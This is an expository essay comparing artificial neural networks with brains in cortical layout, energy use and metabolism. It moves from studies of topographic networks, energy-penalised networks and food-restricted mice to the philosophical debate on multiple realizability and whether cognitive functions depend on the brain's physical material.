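In August 2026, Beyh and colleagues reported a study that does connect units to regions. Each network had 100 units, one for each of 100 regions in the left half of the human cortex. The task was to remember a stimulus and respond only when the same stimulus appeared again among three later ones. The researchers trained 100 networks of each of three types:

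- **Unconstrained:** every unit receives the stimulus and contributes to the response.
- **Restricted input and output:** only the 14 units for visual regions receive the stimulus. The response comes only from 27 units for regions of the default mode network, which lie mostly in areas that combine information from several senses.
- **Real distances:** the same restrictions apply, and training also rewards strong connections between regions that are close together in the brain and weak ones between regions that are far apart.

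The reward for real distances works much like Margalit and colleagues' spatial loss. The reward depends on the correlation between connection strength and closeness, so a network can keep some long connections if its other connections tend to be stronger between closer units.

The researchers then took the five patterns of activity that accounted for most of the variation in each network. They calculated how much variation the same patterns accounted for in fMRI recordings of 100 people doing a different memory task. Since any five patterns account for some variation, they compared the result with 1,000 random sets of five. The networks with real distances scored on average 5.54 standard deviations above the random sets, while the other two types scored about the same as the random sets.

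### Did the other networks have a fair chance?

This is weaker evidence that physical layout matters than it looks, because the comparison depends on how the units are labelled. The method compares unit 17 with region 17, but in an unconstrained network nothing makes unit 17 more like region 17 than region 80. As in the four-unit example, rearranging the units would change the network's score without changing what the network does. An unconstrained network would therefore usually score near chance even if its activity contained exactly the right patterns, because they would be attached to the wrong regions. Restricting the input and output gives the labels a little more meaning, but they are still arbitrary within the input group, within the output group and among the other 59 units.

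Beyh and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled distances, which helps show how much the real layout contributes. They rotated the map of regions on the surface of a sphere and gave each region the distances of the one whose place it took. Neighbours mostly remained neighbours, but the visual regions, for example, might get the distances of regions near the front of the brain. They made 200 shuffled layouts and trained five networks on each.

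These networks still beat the random sets, by 3.42 standard deviations on average. In fMRI recordings, neighbouring regions tend to have similar activity, so a network in which neighbours act alike captures more of the variation than random patterns, even if its layout is wrong. This smoothness therefore accounts for roughly three-fifths of the advantage of the networks with real distances. But the real layout did better than all 200 shuffled ones, so the correct positions also contributed.

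The control shows that the real layout matters among networks whose labels have a spatial meaning. It doesn't show that the unconstrained networks had the wrong activity, because nobody tried to find better labels for them. A fairer test would search for the best assignment of units to regions using some people's recordings, then score it on other people's. This would make the mapping very flexible, since 100 units can be paired with 100 regions in an enormous number of ways, so every type of network would need the same search.

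The score also contains no information about timing. It would be the same if someone put the fMRI scans in a random order. It shows which regions tend to be active together, but little about the steps by which a person or a network remembers a stimulus.

Most of the match comes from the layout, and doing the memory task adds a smaller part. When the researchers fed the trained networks random noise instead of stimuli, most of the patterns that predicted the fMRI recordings remained. The patterns common to both conditions scored 3.79, those that appeared only during the task scored 1.97, and those that appeared only with noise did not score above chance.

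The course of training also shows that layout isn't sufficient. Early on, the connection strengths closely followed the brain's distances, but the networks couldn't yet do the task and predicted the fMRI recordings hardly better than chance. The predictions improved next, and then accuracy on the task. In the last stage, the connection strengths followed the distances somewhat less closely, and the networks developed hubs and more long connections. This fits the idea that brains have long connections, despite the resources they use, because they need them, though removing those connections from a trained network would be a more direct test.

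### Networks built from measured mouse cortex

Results conflict on whether a brain-like layout helps a network learn. In Beyh and colleagues' study, the unconstrained networks learned fastest and reached 92 percent accuracy. Networks with restricted input and output reached 74 percent, and those that also had real distances reached 76 percent. Among the restricted networks, real distances cut the average training needed from about 21,000 rounds to about 12,000.

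Shakiba and colleagues found a much larger benefit. They used a dataset from mouse visual cortex that contains recordings of neurons' activity and the same neurons' positions and connections, traced under an electron microscope. They built recurrent networks of 312 units and placed the units either at the positions of real neurons or on an artificial grid. Some networks started with random weights and others with weights based on how closely the activity of pairs of real neurons was related.

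The table gives the accuracy of five types of network on three simple decision tasks. All but the plain network had a penalty on strong connections between distant units. The penalty also depended on how easily signals could travel between those units by indirect routes.

| Positions | Starting weights | Choice after a delay | Judging noisy stimuli | Respond or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain network) | Random | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
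| Grid | Random | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Real | Random | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Real | From neural activity | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| Real | From neural activity, shuffled | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |

Real positions helped on two of the three tasks, and weights based on neural activity helped most overall. But shuffling those weights among the pairs of units did no harm, which suggests that the benefit came from some general property of the weights, such as how many are strong, rather than from which neurons are paired. Even this is uncertain, because accuracy fell when the researchers drew new values from the same distribution and left them in the original places. That result is hard to reconcile with the harmless shuffling.

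The networks also had only ten rounds of training, and the plain ones had barely begun to learn two of the tasks. The differences between the networks may therefore reflect their learning speed more than what they could eventually do. That could explain part of the conflict with the results of Beyh and colleagues, who trained their networks for far longer, although the tasks and penalties also differed.

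One of the most accurate types of network had only weakly modular connections and little small-world structure. A network can therefore do these tasks well without brain-like wiring, even when it starts from brain data. The study measured the networks' performance and how their connections were organised, but not whether their activity after training resembled a mouse's, so it supports using the cortex as a source of good engineering ideas more than any claim about a shared mechanism.

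### Hands and tools

A topographic network faces a stricter test when it is compared with a part of the brain that its designers did not use to tune it. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Margalit and colleagues' network in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*. They scanned 18 people while they looked at pictures of faces, bodies, hands, tools, other graspable objects, and objects too large to grasp.

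On the underside of the brain, the areas that responded to body parts did not overlap with those that responded to objects. On the outer side of the left hemisphere, the areas were arranged according to the role things play in action. The overlap between the hand and tool areas covered 45 percent of the smaller area, although hands and tools look different and only hands are part of a living thing. Of the three kinds of object, tools activated the largest area, graspable objects a smaller one, and large objects none.

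The researchers showed the same pictures to five copies of the network. Units that preferred body parts and units that preferred objects formed separate clusters, as on the underside of the brain. But the units were not arranged by action. On a scale where 0.5 means no relationship, the overlap between units for hands and units for tools was 0.59, the same as between units for hands and units for other graspable objects.

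Margalit and colleagues designed the network to model the underside of the visual cortex, so this result is not a failure at what it was built to do, but it does limit the claim that smoothness and a general visual task explain how visual cortex is organised. A standard network trained to recognise actions in videos also showed no sign of grouping hands with tools, though it was trained without a spatial loss.

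Cortinovis and colleagues offer two explanations for the arrangement in people. The first is that hands and tools often appear together, so the neurons that respond to them are often active at the same time, and wiring economy would favour placing them side by side. If that is the cause, a topographic network might develop the same arrangement from enough video of people using tools. The second is that the arrangement comes from using tools, since this part of the brain is also active when people move. In that case, a network that only looks at pictures lacks the relevant experience, and adjusting its spatial loss would not supply it.

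## What does a match in energy use and metabolism add?

Long nerve fibres use energy, as does almost everything else in a brain. If a network matched a brain in metabolism, that could mean that the two use similar amounts of energy, that a similar limit on energy shaped how they work, or that the energy supply takes part in the computation in both. These claims need different evidence, and only the last two have much to do with mechanism.

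### Where the brain's energy goes

The human brain uses about 20 watts. According to *The restless brain*, it makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy. Much of this energy is used to pump ions. Sodium flows into a neuron when the neuron receives a signal or fires, and pumps push it out again using ATP, the molecule that powers most processes in a cell.

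Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, estimated how rat brains divide the energy they use for signalling. They calculated the ATP needed to reverse each flow of ions.

| Use of signalling energy | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellar cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving signals at synapses | 50% | 22% |
| Firing (action potentials) | 21% | 17% |
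| Keeping a steady voltage at rest | 20% | 54% |
| Releasing transmitter chemicals | 5% | 4% |
| Recycling transmitter chemicals | 4% | 3% |

Housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules, comes on top of this and takes roughly a quarter of the cerebral cortex's total.

The share of energy used by each signalling process is uncertain. An earlier budget attributed 47 percent of the cortex's signalling energy to action potentials because it relied on measurements from squid, whose nerve fibres let in about four times the minimum sodium needed to fire. Mammalian cortical neurons let in only about a quarter more than the minimum. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that the budgets may underestimate the energy used for recycling at synapses.

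The share of energy used for computation also depends on what counts as computing. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* assigns only 0.1 watts to computation in the human cortex and 35 times as much to long-distance communication.

A brain doing a demanding task uses only about 5 percent more energy than a resting one, according to a review from the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). That is about one extra watt for a 20-watt brain.

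### Brains and AI hardware

Whether a brain is more efficient than AI hardware depends on the unit of comparison. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* points out that the world's largest supercomputer uses over a million times as much power as a brain. But power measures only energy used per second, not the work done in that time, and a supercomputer can do a great deal of work in a second. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) makes the comparison in several units.

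| Unit | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts (brain) | Hundreds of watts for one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Energy per word | About 6 joules | Typically less, for 12 language models |
| Synaptic operations per joule | 3.5 to 35 trillion | Below 3.5 trillion for most of 170 systems |
| Energy for learning | About 22 megawatt-hours for 25 years of life | About the same to train a model with 10 billion parameters |

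The figure of 6 joules per word comes from dividing the brain's 20 watts by a speaking rate of 200 words a minute. It includes the energy for everything else the brain does in that time, such as seeing and regulating the body. The figure for language models leaves out the energy used in training. A model that writes pages of reasoning before a short answer uses far more energy per word of that answer.

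A synaptic operation is one signal crossing one connection, and Olin-Ammentorp treats it as equivalent to one operation on a chip. The figure for the brain is based on neurons firing 0.7 times a second on average. Howarth and colleagues assumed four times a second for rat cortex, and using that rate would make the brain look nearly six times as efficient. The figure for learning includes the energy used by the whole body, at 100 watts. The largest AI training runs use billions of watt-hours, dozens of times as much as those 25 years of life.

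The low energy per word also depends on batching, which means processing many users' requests together. For each token it produces, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and requests in the same batch can share that cost. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly

(*mb* + *k*) / *b*

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy for fetching the weights and *m* is the extra energy for each request. Suppose *k* is 40 joules and *m* is 1 joule. A single request then uses 41 joules per token, but 40 requests together use only 2 joules each.

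### Why similar totals say little about mechanism

In the batching example, energy use falls by 95 percent although the model applies the same weights in the same order. In the brain, total energy use hardly changes when a person switches from resting to solving a hard problem, although the computation presumably changes a lot. So energy use and the algorithm can each change with little or no change in the other. If engineers built a chip that ran a language model on exactly 20 watts, we would learn something about the chip but nothing new about whether the model processes language as people do.

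A breakdown of energy use is more informative than a total, but it can also match for unrelated reasons. Computer chips, like the cortex, use more energy on communication than on computation. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 65,000 times as much. This imbalance is a property of the hardware, so two chips running different programs can both have it.

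### Predicting blood oxygen

A network that predicts fMRI recordings does not necessarily match the brain's metabolism, because fMRI measures blood oxygenation, which is only indirectly related to the energy neurons use. In *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost*, Shokri-Kojori, Tomasi and colleagues (2019) combined fMRI with positron emission tomography (PET), which can track the use of glucose, the brain's main fuel. The relation between the two signals varied across the brain. Glucose use exceeded activity most in the frontoparietal networks, which link areas at the front of the brain with areas further back.

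Even an accurate prediction of the brain's fuel use would not show that the network shares the brain's metabolism. Nothing in the weighted sum that predicts a voxel's response corresponds to glucose, oxygen or ATP. The usual tests also score only how the response differs between images. Most of the brain's energy use continues whatever the person is looking at, so these tests do not measure it.

### Training a network to save energy

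A limit on energy could make two systems alike even if they use different amounts. To study this, researchers add an energy penalty to a network's training loss, much as others penalise long connections:

total loss = task loss + λ × energy

The energy is calculated from the simulation, for example as the average activity of the units. The researcher chooses λ, the weight given to saving energy relative to doing the task.

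Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, left out the task loss altogether to test whether saving energy is enough to produce predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and suppresses what it expected, so most of its activity signals surprises.

Their recurrent network had 784 units, one for each pixel in a small picture of a handwritten digit. Its input was a sequence of ten digits in numerical order, starting from any digit and going from nine back to zero, with different handwriting each time. Training changed only the connections between units, so the network could not turn its input down, but activity from one picture could counteract the input from the next.

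For each unit, the researchers added the brightness of its pixel to the input from other units. The unit's output was this sum if positive and zero otherwise. The loss was the average absolute value of the sum over all units and pictures.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8. If the other units send −0.8, the sum is zero and so is the loss. If they send −5, the unit is also silent, but the sum is −4.2 and the loss is 4.2. A penalty on output alone would be zero in both cases, although the second needs much stronger signals between units. In the brain, those signals use a lot of energy.

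The networks learned to suppress the digit that was about to appear, and their predictions became more precise as the sequence went on. The units also divided into types, although the loss did not require this. On average, about 17 units in each network carried predictions and 552 responded to surprises, such as a digit out of order.

When Ali and colleagues disabled the prediction units, energy use still fell after the first digit but then stopped falling. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect. They concluded that the networks predict quickly through connections among the units that signal surprises, and more slowly through prediction units that gather evidence over several digits. Networks trained on sequences of colour photographs also developed both types of unit, though far fewer of them.

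### Is it energy or prediction?

This loss is smallest when the input from other units exactly cancels the next picture, which is the same as predicting the picture except for a minus sign. That makes the result less surprising than it sounds. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little to no difference" here between saving energy and predicting the input. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* argues more generally that an efficient code for sequences has to be predictive. The experiment therefore can't show that brains predict because they need to save energy, rather than because prediction is useful in itself. The division into types of unit is better evidence, since it was not built into the loss.

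Networks with similar energy use can work differently, even within one small simulation. The researchers penalized some of the comparison networks for their output and the size of their weights, setting the penalty so that these networks would use about as much simulated energy as the originals. These networks could use nearly as little energy, but they did so by suppressing a broad area of the picture instead of the expected digit.

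Later studies extended the idea to more realistic models. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, used units that fire spikes. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, gave a network a series of patches from natural scenes, as if it were moving its eyes, and information about each movement. Trained only to save energy, the network learned to predict the input that would follow each movement and suppress it. To do this, it had to convert eye positions into positions in the scene. This result is more specific than prediction alone, and nobody trained the network directly to represent positions that way.

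### A simulated penalty is not a real cost

Critics can object that none of these networks saves any energy. A neuron that stays silent leaves more ATP for other uses, but these networks run on the same chips as other networks, and an ordinary chip does roughly the same multiplications whether a unit is active or silent. Calculating the penalty even adds a little work.

The reply is that the limit matters because it affects the solution. If an engineer designs a bridge on a computer, a limit on steel will change the design, even though the computer contains none of that steel. Likewise, a simulated energy limit can show which ways of processing images would use little energy in a brain. This reply is convincing if the claim is only that an energy limit helps explain why brains work as they do.

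But the penalty also has to resemble the energy neurons actually use. Ali and colleagues measured simulated energy by giving one-third of the weight to activity and two-thirds to signals between units. Their comparison came out much the same when they varied the weight on activity from zero to ten times its original value. Their measure still omits the upkeep of long connections and the energy neurons use at rest, which is a fifth of signalling energy in the rat cortex and more than half in the cerebellum.

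Researchers could test the explanation more directly by training networks with a realistic energy penalty, a deliberately wrong one or none, then comparing each with brain recordings. If networks trained with the wrong penalty matched the recordings just as well, the match would show only that some pressure towards low activity helps.

A simulated energy penalty cannot replace real energy use if the claim is that energy supply takes part in the computation. The penalty has no further effect once training ends and the network's weights are fixed, whereas a brain still needs fuel after it has learned a task, and its processing may change when fuel is scarce.

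### Vision in food-restricted mice

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, looked for such a change in the visual cortex. They restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice were at 85 percent of their normal weight. The mice ate until they were full before each recording, so the results reflect a long shortage of food rather than immediate hunger.

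In food-restricted mice watching a film, neurons received excitatory currents 29 percent smaller than in well-fed mice, and reversing those currents took 29 percent less ATP. If these currents use about half of the cortex's signalling energy, as Howarth and colleagues estimate, the reduction saves roughly 15 percent of that energy. Imaging of ATP in living mice confirmed that the neurons were using less ATP.

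Even so, the neurons fired as often as before, because two other changes made up for the weaker currents:

- The neurons' electrical resistance rose by 22 percent, so a given current changed their voltage more.
- Their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the level at which they fire.

These changes also made the neurons more sensitive to random fluctuations in voltage. A neuron that normally fires for vertical stripes now fired more often for slightly tilted ones. On average, a neuron responded to a 32 percent broader range of orientations.

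The loss of precision affected only fine distinctions. The researchers could use the neurons' activity to tell a scene filmed outdoors from one filmed in a cage as well in food-restricted mice as in well-fed mice, but they were worse at telling similar scenes apart in the food-restricted mice. In a water maze, mice had to swim towards stripes at a particular angle to find a platform. Food-restricted mice did as well as the others when the wrong stripes differed from the right ones by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the difference between the groups was not significant.

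### Fuel or a signal about fuel

Food-restricted mice had low levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the amount of fat. When Padamsey and colleagues gave some of these mice leptin for ten days, the mice's neurons regained their normal precision even though food was still restricted. So the neurons had become less precise in response to a signal that the body's reserves were low, not because they lacked the fuel to work precisely.

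A functionalist can accept all of this, because leptin has causes and effects and so can appear in a functional description as an input that adjusts precision. A network could have a similar input without using any less electricity. In *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, a simulated cortical area adapts to scarce energy by weakening its connections, much as the mice did.

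A critic can answer that such a network copies the adjustment without the reason for it. In a mouse, the currents that carry visual information are the same ones that use up ATP, so saving energy directly changes the signal. Rosa Cao's argument that metabolism and information processing are entangled goes further than this study. The mouse experiment shows that energy reserves regulate how precisely the cortex works, but it doesn't show that a system without this regulation couldn't see.

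A follow-up with female mice supports the more limited reading. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found that females lost the same share of their weight as males but showed no significant fall in leptin or in their visual cortex's ATP use or precision. The researchers could not rule out a smaller effect. But the females' visual cortex continued to function with little or none of the change seen in males, so that change is probably not essential to its function.

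The experiment suggests a good test for networks. A researcher could fit a network to recordings from well-fed male mice, cut its simulated energy budget, and check whether its units keep the same average activity while becoming less selective. A network that passed would match both the brain's normal activity and its response to scarcity. The test would work on few current networks, because most have nothing that corresponds to an energy budget after training.

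### Does independence from the medium waste energy?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta uses energy to make a broader argument against functionalism in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). A computation is medium independent if it doesn't matter what physical material carries it out. Chirimuuta calls a system *practically* medium independent if a formal description of it accounts for all its known abilities, and if people could feasibly build something that fits the description from a fundamentally different material. An ordinary digital computer passes this test. Chirimuuta argues that a brain probably does not:

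1. Brains evolved under strict limits on energy and materials.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to make use of as many of a material's physical properties as possible.
3. A practically medium-independent system leaves most of those properties unused. It also needs extra resources to stop them from interfering, as when a computer uses fans to control its temperature.
4. Such a system would therefore have been too wasteful to evolve, so the brain's abilities probably depend on the material it is made of.

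Signalling with one arm illustrates the second step. If a person holds the arm either up or down, each position carries one bit. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, each position carries four bits, but the code then depends on how arms move and would be hard to transfer to a lamp that is only on or off.

Brains do seem to exploit their material in this way. Chirimuuta cites Sterling and Laughlin's *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), according to which most signalling in the brain uses local chemical reactions that take little energy, and neurons use action potentials, which take more, for fast signals over long distances. Current artificial networks represent little or none of this chemistry. Simulations of it exist, but they need too much computing power to extend to a whole brain circuit.

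Action potentials also suggest a limit to the argument. An action potential either happens or doesn't, much like a digital signal, and its exact size usually matters little. Evolution therefore seems to have favoured reliability over long distances, even though this leaves some capacity unused. Chirimuuta recognises that noise limits how many physical properties a system can exploit, and that digital computers are worth the extra resources they use when people need precision. A general argument about efficiency therefore can't settle how far the brain depends on its material, which has to be considered for each kind of signal.

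Chirimuuta says that the efficiency of medium-dependent systems explains why brains use so little energy compared with digital AI. Brains do draw less power and use less energy to learn, but Olin-Ammentorp estimates that language models use less energy per word. Chirimuuta could fairly reply that producing words is only one of a brain's abilities, and that a language model does not reproduce the rest.

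A functionalist can also accept the conclusion without giving up multiple realizability. A silicon copy of a brain might still think even if it needed so much power that nobody would build it. Chirimuuta replies that possibility in principle matters less than philosophers have assumed, because we learn little about existing minds or machines from a claim about what no one could ever build. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that existing or foreseeable machines realise human mental states than against the claim that some machine could.

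The argument also applies to the brain's abilities taken together. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence, including consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware, but allows that artificial networks may have an alien kind of intelligence. Even if that is right, a chip might carry out one function, such as detecting edges, in the same steps as the visual cortex. Chirimuuta notes that in work by Arkhipov and colleagues (2018), a very simplified model of one layer of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a much more detailed one.

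## How much of the brain's physical make-up belongs to a cognitive function?

A network has to match a brain's wiring or energy use only if that feature is part of the function in question. If recognising a dog just means arriving at the right label, neither matters. If it also means seeing less precisely when the body's reserves run low, as the food-restricted mice did, then part of metabolism may matter too. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which physical features belong to a cognitive function, mostly by disputing how common multiple realization is.

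### Categories that cut across physics

Jerry Fodor made the classic case for leaving physical detail out in *Special Sciences* (1974). The special sciences are the sciences other than basic physics, such as psychology and economics. Fodor accepted that every event they study is a physical event, but denied that their categories match physical ones. A payment, for example, may be a coin changing hands, a signature on a cheque or a change in a bank's database, and physics has no category that contains all payments and nothing else.

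As Fodor understood reduction, scientists who wanted to reduce psychology to a physical science would need laws linking each psychological category to a physical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out why he thought multiple realizability rules this out:

1. If people, octopuses and machines can be hungry in physically different ways, the physical side of the law for hunger has to be a list: "state A, or state B, or state C", and so on.
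2. Such a list is very unlikely to be a category in any physical science, or to appear in any of its laws.
3. So psychology does not reduce to a physical science, even though every mental event is a physical event.

Pylyshyn gave an example of what a purely physical account would miss. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that the emergency number is 911 can predict that the next key will almost certainly be 1. But people can learn the number, notice a crash and press a key in an unlimited number of physically different ways, so a description of one pedestrian's neurons and muscles would explain that case without revealing the general rule.

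Reductionists reply that a reduction can consist of several identities, one for each kind of system. Temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but it is something else in a solid and something else in a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Physicists still count temperature as a successful reduction. In 1969, David Lewis suggested that pain could likewise be one state in human brains and another in octopus brains, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 3 the next.

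Under this reply, reduction still holds even though the physical states differ. A network could therefore share a human function on either view without sharing the brain's wiring or metabolism, but neither view shows that any network does.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that multiple realization looks common only because philosophers describe brains in more detail than minds. Philosophers use one word, "pain", for what a person and an octopus feel, but list the differences between the two brains in detail. The two pains would also differ if they were described in as much detail, because they have different causes and effects. The brains, in turn, have a good deal in common when described more coarsely. Bechtel and Mundale expected types of mental state to correspond to types of brain state if we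 describe both at the same level of detail.

Neuroscientists study macaques to learn about human vision, and they use what they know about function to divide the brain into areas. Bechtel and Mundale also argued that these methods would not succeed if each species had its own physical basis for the same function.

Ken Aizawa replied in *Neuroscience and Multiple Realization* (2009) that the success of brain mapping is compatible with multiple realization. Neuroscientists can use function to identify brain areas even if other creatures perform that function differently, and they can compare two brains without assuming that the brains work alike. A mechanic can likewise learn about diesel engines by comparing them with petrol engines. Aizawa's reply seems right, though the success of research on macaques counts against the extreme view that related species have little physically in common.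 That success is not evidence about artificial networks, which share no ancestors with us.

Whether memory has the same physical basis in different species depends on the grain at which we compare them. People and bees rely on different brain structures for memory. But John Bickle argued in 2003 that the same chain of molecular reactions turns short-term memories into long-term ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, and that memory therefore has a single physical basis. Aizawa answered that the proteins in this chain, and the genes for them, vary between species. Using a consistent grain does not tell us whether to compare brain structures, chains of reactions or the proteins themselves. To choose, we need a reason to treat some physical differences as more important than others.

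### Corkscrews, watches and ferrets

In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro proposed that a physical difference between two things makes them different realizations of a function only if it affects how they perform that function. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. The same is true if they differ only in being made of steel or aluminium, since both metals are rigid enough for the job. By this standard, running the same network on a more efficient chip does not produce a second realization, because it changes the energy use but not the steps.

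Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two devices do a job in the same way, there is only one realization. If they do it in different ways, they are different kinds of thing, and scientists will have little to say about both. All mousetraps can catch mice, but Shapiro calls generalisations like that "numbingly dull".

Thomas Polger and Shapiro later developed this into criteria for multiple realization. For a psychological state, they amount to the following:

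1. Psychology classifies the two systems as the same.
2. Neuroscience, or whichever science studies the parts, classifies them as different.
3. The features that make them different for neuroscience are among those that make them the same for psychology. In other words, the differing parts have to be the ones that do the job.
4. The systems differ more in their parts than they do psychologically.

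Shapiro used watches to explain the last requirement. Suppose two watches have springs of slightly different lengths, so that one runs fast and the other slow. They still keep time in the same way, because the physical difference only produces a small difference in timekeeping. A digital watch keeps time in a different way from both.

The criteria exclude some famous examples. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres in developing ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see, apparently with a different physical basis for vision. However, the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, so the function was not quite the same. As Polger notes, sceptics point out that the ferrets' auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the structure was not so different either.

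Polger and Shapiro accept that some cases of multiple realization are genuine. In 2012 they argued that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects do not meet the criteria, but in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) they concluded that these eyes do. Their change of verdict suggests that the criteria leave a lot to judgment.

Aizawa answers Shapiro's dilemma without relying on loose similarities. He argues that a change in one part sometimes cancels a change in another, so different parts produce exactly the same result. The lobster circuits, with their balancing connections, seem to work this way. The food-restricted mice show why we need to specify the result. Their neurons kept their firing rate but lost precision, so the mice had two ways of producing that rate but did not see equally well with both.

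### Does computation guarantee multiple realization?

Many people find multiple realizability obvious because they think of the mind as software, which can run on different machines. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, think this rests on an ambiguity in the word "abstract". A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, is an abstract object, like a perfect circle. It has unlimited memory, so no physical thing is identical to it. A description of a brain as computing something is abstract in a different sense, because it leaves out physical detail.

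Leaving a detail out of a description does not show that the detail could have been different. Physicists can describe how a ball rolls down a slope without mentioning most of the ball's properties, but nobody concludes from this that rolling is multiply realizable. A physical computer works through causes and effects that depend on its materials, so some physical computations may be possible in many materials and others in very few.

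If we define computation as a process that can run in any suitable medium, then every computation is multiply realizable, but we still have to find out whether thinking is a computation of that kind. Similarly, if a brain area and a layer of a network both fit the description "extracts the shapes of objects", we still don't know whether they do so in the same way, or whether the brain's materials are needed for the rest of what the brain does.

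### One operation in two retinas

Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, answers Shapiro with an example from early vision. Where a dark area shades gradually into a light one, people see illusory stripes called Mach bands, a thin dark one at the dark end of the gradient and a thin bright one at the light end. Horseshoe crabs and cats perceive them too.

The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which active cells reduce the activity of their neighbours. Suppose a row of cells receives light of intensity 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20 and 20, and each cell's output is its own input minus a fifth of the sum of its two neighbours' inputs. The outputs of the five inner cells are 6, 5, 9, 13 and 12. The 5 is lower than the plain dark area's 6, and the 13 is higher than the plain light area's 12, so the calculation produces both stripes.

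The crab and the mammal use very different parts for lateral inhibition. The crab's eye has about a thousand units, whose nerve fibres send side branches to their neighbours in what looks like a random tangle. The mammalian retina has neat layers and many more types of cell, and inhibition seems to begin in a sheet of electrically linked horizontal cells. The crab's cells use histamine as a transmitter, and the mammal's use GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that perform lateral inhibition, and a drug that blocks transmitter release would not affect them.

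These differences are much greater than the difference between two watches with springs of different lengths. They also involve the parts that do the inhibiting, as Polger and Shapiro's third criterion requires. Lateral inhibition explains why unrelated animals see the same illusion, so the shared generalisation is informative.

Weiskopf uses the same case to argue against Bechtel and Mundale. The coarse description that an animal's eye uses lateral inhibition is enough to explain why the animal sees Mach bands at all, but explaining their exact width and brightness requires the details of its retina. Scientists also have good reason to mix coarse and fine descriptions, such as when they know what a cell does and want to list the mechanisms that might do it. So a coarse description of the function and a fine description of the parts can belong in the same explanation.

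The example has two weaknesses. First, the explanation of Mach bands may be wrong, as Weiskopf acknowledges. If the light jumped straight from 10 to 20, the calculation above would give 4 and 14 at the edge, which would mean even stronger stripes, but people don't seem to see Mach bands at sharp edges. Weiskopf replies that the two retinas would still share lateral inhibition, whatever causes the bands. Second, the two retinas differ in more than materials. The crab's cells inhibit themselves as well as their neighbours, while horizontal cells don't inhibit themselves. The retinas therefore share an operation, but their algorithms aren't equivalent in every detail.

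Shapiro had drawn the opposite conclusion from lateral inhibition. He thought it recurs because there are only a few ways to build a living system that processes images, an idea similar to the contravariance principle. Weiskopf agrees that there are constraints, but argues that most concern organisation and that many physical mechanisms can satisfy them. Artificial networks support this for simple operations. A unit in a convolutional network with weights of −0.2, 1 and −0.2 performs the calculation above exactly. Weiskopf also accepts that the more precisely we specify what a whole system does, the fewer physical systems are likely to fit the description.

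### Why a function may need its material

Rosa Cao's argument starts from that last point. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao accepts the functionalist's definition of mental states and argues that it leaves much less room for different materials than Putnam supposed:

1. A mental state is defined by its causal role, so a system has that state only if its parts really play the required causal roles.
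2. Physical things differ in what they can do, so every role limits what can fill it. The more a part has to do, the fewer things can replace it.
3. Parts of the brain do far more than pass on electrical signals, and the same part often does several jobs at once.
4. So there may be few materials, or none very different from the brain's own, that could fill all these roles under the actual laws of nature.

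Most of the evidence concerns the third step. Neurons do more than add up their inputs and either fire or not. A single branch of a neuron can release transmitter without the rest of the cell taking part. Nitric oxide signals by spreading through tissue instead of crossing a synapse. Astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as the startle response. A neuron's activity also changes how it will respond in future, so a full account of its output has to include changes to the neuron itself.

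Metabolism and signalling overlap too. ATP carries signals between cells as well as fuelling them. Dopamine helps control thought and action, and also affects blood flow. Cao attributes this overlap to evolution, which adds new uses to parts that already have others. Once many processes depend on a molecule, replacing it disrupts all of them. The brain couldn't simply swap the signalling molecule adenosine for the similar guanosine, for example, because neurons also have receptors for guanosine, and the two molecules' effects only partly overlap.

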